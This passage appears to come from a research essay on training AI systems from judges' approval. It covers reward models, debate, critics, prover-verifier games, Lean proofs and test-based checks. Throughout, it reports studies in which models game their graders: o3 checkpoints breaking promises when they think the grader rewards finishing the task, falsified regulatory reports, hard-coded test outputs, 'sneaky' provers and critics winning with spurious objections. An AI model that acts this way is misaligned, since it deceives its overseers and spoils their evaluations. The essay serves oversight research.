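*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The paper reports a similar pattern on a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

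The method seems to measure what it should. The gap on a harmless matter of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in a model that another organization had trained to reward hack. But the o3 results come from unfinished versions of a 2025 model, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. These results don't show how often a current model would break a promise.

A good test result can be weak evidence that a model values honesty. When the late checkpoint correctly guesses that a test's grader rewards honesty, it keeps its promise 91% of the time. If a model that valued honesty for its own sake kept its promise at the same rate, a kept promise would not help tell the two apart. Low cheating rates like those in Gray Swan's tracker are compatible with either kind of model. Training against the broken promises that do turn up may not help, since it may only teach the model more about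 what the grader rewards.

Reading the model's reasoning helps somewhat. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. But they did what the grader wanted in 39% to 42%, so they sometimes did so without mentioning the grader.

### How much truth helps

Experiments by Jones and colleagues give some support to two reasons for optimism, that truth is easier to defend than falsehood and that judges learn. Their best estimate of truth's advantage comes from 677 conversations in which the participant initially disagreed with the model and the model's track record did not predict whether it was right this time. The model persuaded the participant 81% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

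Truth's advantage was about 1 point when people were 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. Most of the difference came from people who were right, who became much harder to persuade as their confidence rose. But participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to consult an AI model about things they don't already know. The advantage seems to require discussion too, since it disappeared when the model stated an answer without arguing for it.

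The model persuaded people 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones, so their approval is a weak cue that an answer is true. If the model is equally likely to be right or wrong when it disputes someone's answer, and the person gives in, the chance that the model was right is .81/(.81 + .71), or 53%. The same calculation gives 66% for human advisors, who succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones.

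Some of the models' advantage also came from concessions. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded when it had to defend a false answer, and almost never when it defended a true one. Without those conversations, the overall advantage shrinks and is only borderline statistically significant. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, and training a policy to win approval would do little to encourage conceding.

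Optimization could still turn a small advantage for right answers into a large one, as it does with a slight preference for flattery. If a policy starts out right half the time, and each answer's reward is its chance of persuading the judge, the effect depends on how much more persuasive right answers are. With β = 0.05, if right answers persuade the judge 81% of the time and wrong ones 71%, the odds of a right answer are multiplied by e^(0.10/0.05), or 7.4, and the policy ends up right 88% of the time. With the 1-point gap that Jones and colleagues found among less confident people, that figure is only 55%. These calculations assume the gap is the same on every question. Where the wrong answer is more persuasive, the same optimization makes it more likely, and the policy may also get better at arguing for wrong answers as it trains. A formal debate between two models might give right answers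 a bigger advantage than a conversation with one.

Feedback affected an advisor's success more than the truth of its advice did. In the third experiment, just four corrections cut the success rate of the advisor that was always wrong from 48% to 21%. A developer can give raters the same kind of feedback by mixing in questions with known answers and telling them when a model has misled them. This will teach raters which sources and arguments to distrust on questions that someone can check, but a policy that behaves differently on questions no one can check will keep their trust on those.

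## Can the cues be repaired or replaced?

Telling raters when a model has misled them teaches them to use their cues more carefully, but it doesn't give them better cues. Some researchers would keep training on a judge's verdicts but change what the judge sees or how the judge uses it.

A developer can train the judge to discount a misleading cue, give the judge more evidence, or replace the judge's opinion with a check, such as having a computer verify a proof. These changes act on different terms of the lens equation. Suppose a judge starts with predictability of .4, matching of .7, consistency of .8 and C of zero.

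| Change | Predictability (R_e) | Matching (G) | Consistency (R_s) | Achievement (r_a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .4 | .7 | .8 | .22 |
| The judge weighs the existing cues correctly | .4 | 1 | .8 | .32 |
| The judge gets better evidence | .8 | .7 | .8 | .45 |
| A perfect check replaces the judge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Discounting a cue changes its utilization, which can improve matching, but the judge still can't do better than the cues allow. New evidence raises predictability, but matching will fall if the judge overlooks or underweights it. A perfect check makes one cue identical to correctness, so the judge no longer needs to weigh the others.

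### Discounting a misleading cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favored features (a correlation of +.36) that people slightly disliked (−.12), and then tried to retrain the preference away. They took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the losing answer to add jargon, and the original winner kept its label as the winner. This label is fairly safe, since the losing answer had already lost without the jargon. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that the new data would not differ too much from normal use.

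Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the retrained reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4% before retraining. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

The new pairs always trained the reward model to penalize the feature, even if it hadn't overrated the feature before. People favored lists about as much as the reward models did, so there was little to correct. The reward models already chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. More disagreement with people about flattery isn't clearly bad, because a judge that favors flattery less than people do may be closer to the truth.

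The retrained models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs for testing reward models. Both this test and the rewritten pairs use answers written in advance, so neither shows how a policy trained on the corrected reward would behave.

### When the bias moves

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on an open reward model's scores, minus a penalty for each token in the answer. They did four runs each with no penalty, a medium penalty and a strong penalty.

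| | No penalty | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Discrimination of stated confidence | .72 | .71 | .65 |

Discrimination is again the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. A developer who looked only at length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty had worked. When the model was trained without the penalty, its trivia accuracy and confidence stayed about the same as before training, so the penalty caused the damage.

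One likely reason is that hedges take up words. A model that has to be brief can drop "I'm not certain, but", and reward models tend to score confident answers highly anyway. However, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points mainly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy under the strong penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

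A fixed set of answers can't reveal such a problem, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and correctness, each measured in standard deviations, and only correctness matters. In the developer's test set, the three features happen to be uncorrelated. When the developer removes length from the sum, the reward's correlation with correctness on this set rises from .58 to .71, which looks like a clear improvement.

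Training, however, draws on the policy's own answers, in which the features may be correlated. If they are jointly normal, optimizing a reward with a KL penalty raises each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Dropping length from the reward therefore changes each of the other averages by minus that feature's correlation with length, divided by β. With β = 1:

| Length's correlation with correctness | Length's correlation with confidence | Change in correctness | Change in confidence | Effect of the correction |
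|---|---|---|---|---|
| −.5 | 0 | +.5 | 0 | Removes the bias |
| +.3 | −.5 | −.3 | +.5 | Moves it to confidence |
| +.5 | 0 | −.5 | 0 | Removes a useful cue |

The developer sees the same improvement on the test set in all three cases. Knowing the true correctness of every test answer wouldn't help, because the cases differ only in answers that aren't in the set. Lamparth and colleagues base their proof on an example like this. The proof assumes the test answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, a developer who knows β can reweight them to predict the effect of training, but the prediction becomes unreliable when training favors answers the starting policy rarely gives.

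They also prove that comparing two trained policies would be enough. The developer trains one on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward, then compares their answers for true worth and for every feature that shouldn't matter. For practical use, they recommend using best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Someone still has to measure true worth, and the comparison can't rule out a shift to a feature that nobody tracked.

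None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with this evidence. Five lowered true worth in at least one setting, though two of these did so only in the team's own retests. Twelve others had improved a policy's answers, but their developers hadn't tracked the other features. The remaining thirteen had no measure of how the policy's true performance changed. Many of these methods may work well, but the published results don't show that they do.

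In one of the retests, a published method for removing length bias cut the average correlation between reward and length from .32 to .04 across a set of answers to many prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four strong reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. Bias among answers to the same prompt is what matters here, because those are the answers that best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning compare.

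### Judging the policy's latest answers

A developer can keep updating a reward model as the policy changes, instead of correcting it once. Gao and colleagues calculated that fresh labels could move the peak further out but didn't test this over repeated rounds. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested repeated updates on two tasks with no automatic check, writing short stories and planning AI safety experiments. A strong Claude model served as the expert. A weaker model graded the policy during training and learned from the expert's written comments on the policy's latest answers.

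Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, which set the ceiling. With the weak grader unchanged, the expert's scores peaked at only 8% of the possible gain for stories and 39% for plans, then began to fall within a few hundred steps. Retraining the grader on fresh comments recovered about 80% of the gain for stories with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For plans, it recovered the whole gain with 10 times fewer.

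When Ye and Benton retrained the grader on the expert's scores without the written reasons, the policy exploited it sooner. The reasons identify the cue that should have revealed a bad answer, which scores alone don't do. Rewriting the grader's instructions helped much less than retraining, recovering at most about 35% of the gain. Ye and Benton also found overoptimization hard to undo, which is a reason to update the grader early.

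As with Gao's gold judge, the expert's score counted as the truth. The method can keep a cheap judge close to an expensive one, but it also passes on the expensive judge's mistakes. If an answer fools the expert, the fresh comments on it will be favorable.

### Debate with verified quotations

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could supply the evidence a judge lacks by arguing for opposing answers. Each system would have a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge could learn of flaws that are hard to find but easy to recognize once pointed out.

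Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this on hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. Only the debaters had the story. Each debater defended an assigned answer over three rounds, in up to 150 words per round. A program marked the quotations that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

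| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate cut human judges' errors by almost half compared with a single adviser. The marked quotations gave judges a cue that debaters could not fake, whereas the reward model in Wen's reading experiment could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. A debater can still quote a real passage misleadingly, but the opponent can quote the lines around it.

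Khan and colleagues found that using best-of-n selection to make a single adviser more persuasive made a language model judge less accurate. But the judge became more accurate when they made both debaters more persuasive, because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more. This is the strongest evidence that selecting for approval can favor truth without using known answers. However, a few quoted lines can often settle the questions they used, and the judges couldn't read the story. In other experiments on the same dataset, debate helped less or not at all when judges had the text, so some of its benefit probably comes from debaters finding the relevant passage for them.

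### Solutions written to be checked

A developer can also train a model to write answers that are easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether they were correct.

They wanted a combination with two properties. In the ideal case, the prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness), and no similar model can write a wrong solution that the verifier accepts (soundness). To approach this, they trained the two models in alternating rounds:

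1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the known answers.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it gets a high reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for ones that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. Solutions from both roles go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

Ordinary cues fail when wrong answers are built to look right. The sneaky role puts such answers into the verifier's training, so the verifier has to find cues that still separate them from correct ones. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, even for provers that Kirchner and colleagues trained separately to attack it. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and training was unstable with one 10,000 times smaller.

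People benefited too. Given 45 seconds per solution, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. However, they became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover for correct final answers alone. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. So an accurate reward can also destroy the cues people rely on, because it doesn't reward keeping them. The helpful prover stayed readable but solved fewer problems, a loss they call a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model could avoid the tax by reasoning without having to be readable and then writing a separate explanation for the reader.

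The method needs problems with known answers. It could still help with other questions if the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to them, but this experiment didn't test whether it does.

### More evidence for human judges

Two later experiments tried debate on people with prior beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. After debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for language models role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

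In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper reports as a carryover of the benefit, but the p-value is 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of one. Results for model judges were mixed. In one version of the test, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

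People's accuracy in both studies remained well below the 88% that Khan's judges reached. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in many ways. One difference is that a verified quotation from a story can settle a question about that story, while few disputed claims about the world have such a decisive source.

Another obstacle is that judges often see an AI system's answer before they form their own view. *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to help people who have the output of a system they know to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." Accepting such answers is usually right, so a judge has little reason to look at the evidence in the cases where the answer is wrong.

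### Critics when nothing is hidden

A critic can point out flaws even when the judge already has the whole question and the answer, so that there are no missing documents to supply. Earlier studies found that model-written critiques help people find errors in summaries and code, though the critics also report problems that don't exist.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic. The judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

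The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and had no clear effect for the other two. For one of the three, the gain was only 7 points when the instructions were simpler. Where the critic helped, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement, so one critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

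Elasky and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, which the judge can verify by tracing that one case. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges checked less once there was a critic, often just summarizing the disagreement. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell from the experiment which one matters more. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

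These critics hadn't been trained to win. Kenton and colleagues, whose baseline policy learned to exploit its judge on competition mathematics, also trained a version in which one model played both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

With the critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with true labels as the reward, and then stayed near that peak instead of falling. This stability may matter more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Some of it may come from slower training, though, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on writing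 solutions.

The critic is also trained to win approval, so it can learn to exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long text. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but it also prevents the critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In another group's experiment with a similar design, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

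### Replacing judgment with a proof

For some tasks, the developer can check correctness without relying on a judge's impression. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. Nobody needs to understand the argument, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result.

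The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was a famous open problem about polyhedra, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polyhedron is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. The conjecture was that some polynomial in the number of sides limits the diameter of every polyhedron. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-written disproof on November 24, 2026, and that it passed Lean's check. The mathematician Gil Kalai also describes the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026).

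Formal checking can also reveal errors that human reviewers missed. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. According to Axiom Math, the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The experts who had accepted those arguments were right about the theorem, but their approval would have given a judge no sign of the errors.

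Lean certifies only the statement that someone wrote down, so a person still has to read the theorem and its definitions and judge whether they mean what they should. For example, to disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, one has to show that *for every polynomial there is a polyhedron* whose diameter exceeds it. If someone swapped the order and wrote that *for every polyhedron there is a polynomial* that its diameter exceeds, the statement would be trivially true, because the polynomial can be the constant zero. Lean would accept a proof of either statement. Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, but for the classification of finite simple groups even the statement is long, since it has to define whole families of groups and 26 exceptional ones.

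### What tests leave out

Programmers mostly rely on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program that fails a correct test is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong on other inputs. A program that gives wrong results on 10% of inputs would pass two randomly chosen tests 81% of the time, but would pass 34 of them only 3% of the time. This is why Wen's reward, which was based on two easy tests, was a weak cue.

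Adding tests helps less when the policy trains on them. The calculation assumes that a program's faults are unrelated to the choice of tests, but training favors whatever passes, including programs with the expected results hard-coded, which pass no matter how many tests they were built for. Tests that the policy never trains on are better, as long as the developer doesn't select on their results so often that they become part of the reward too.

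A formal specification covers all inputs at once, but it can leave out something important. If a sorting program only has to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Some requirements, such as that colleagues can understand and extend the code, are hard to specify formally.

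How much this matters in practice depends on what counts as success. The benchmark SWE-bench uses tests to check whether a change solves a real problem from an open-source project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had maintainers of such projects review AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The AI agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so the share may be lower for current ones.

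Test results are by definition a perfect cue to whether code passes its tests, but a much weaker cue to whether a maintainer would accept it. Suppose half of all changes pass, and maintainers accept half of those and none that fail. The validity of passing as a cue to acceptance is then .58, close to the average achievement of .55 that Karelaia and Hogarth found for human judges. Rewarding test results alone could also make code harder to maintain, just as rewarding final answers alone made solutions harder to read in Kirchner's study.

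### Which tasks allow which repair

Exact checks suit tasks where someone can state in advance the conditions a right answer must meet, such as formal mathematics, many logic puzzles and parts of programming. These checks are becoming practical for more work as AI agents take over writing formal proofs.

More evidence is useful when no program can decide the question but a person could recognize an error once it is found. This is true of code reviews, factual claims with good sources, and questions about long documents, which a quotation can settle. A critic is less useful if the judge can't follow the criticism, or if the evidence doesn't exist yet, as with a forecast.

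For tasks without either, developers can only improve how the judge uses existing cues. One such task is choosing a promising research project, since the result may not be known for years. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only 92 pairs with confidently held labels. Even on these, estimated agreement among people was 77%, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60%. By the earlier formula for pairs, those figures correspond to correlations of about .75 and .31, though with so few pairs the model's 60% could be off by 10 points either way.

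Training can narrow such a gap. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a language model trained on experts' ratings to rate critiques of arguments. It kept its advantage over the original model when the critiques were reworded, so it hadn't only learned to recognize a style. But it improved mostly at spotting poor critiques, many of them written by models. A judge like this may be able to filter out bad work but not pick the best.

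Many real tasks have parts of each kind. A program has to give the right results, be readable to colleagues, and solve a real problem. A developer could require each program to pass hidden tests, have a critic look for faults that the tests miss, and ask maintainers to compare only the programs that remain. The maintainers would then spend their time on qualities that only they can judge. But training pressure would fall on those same qualities, so the developer would have to keep collecting the maintainers' verdicts on the policy's newest programs.
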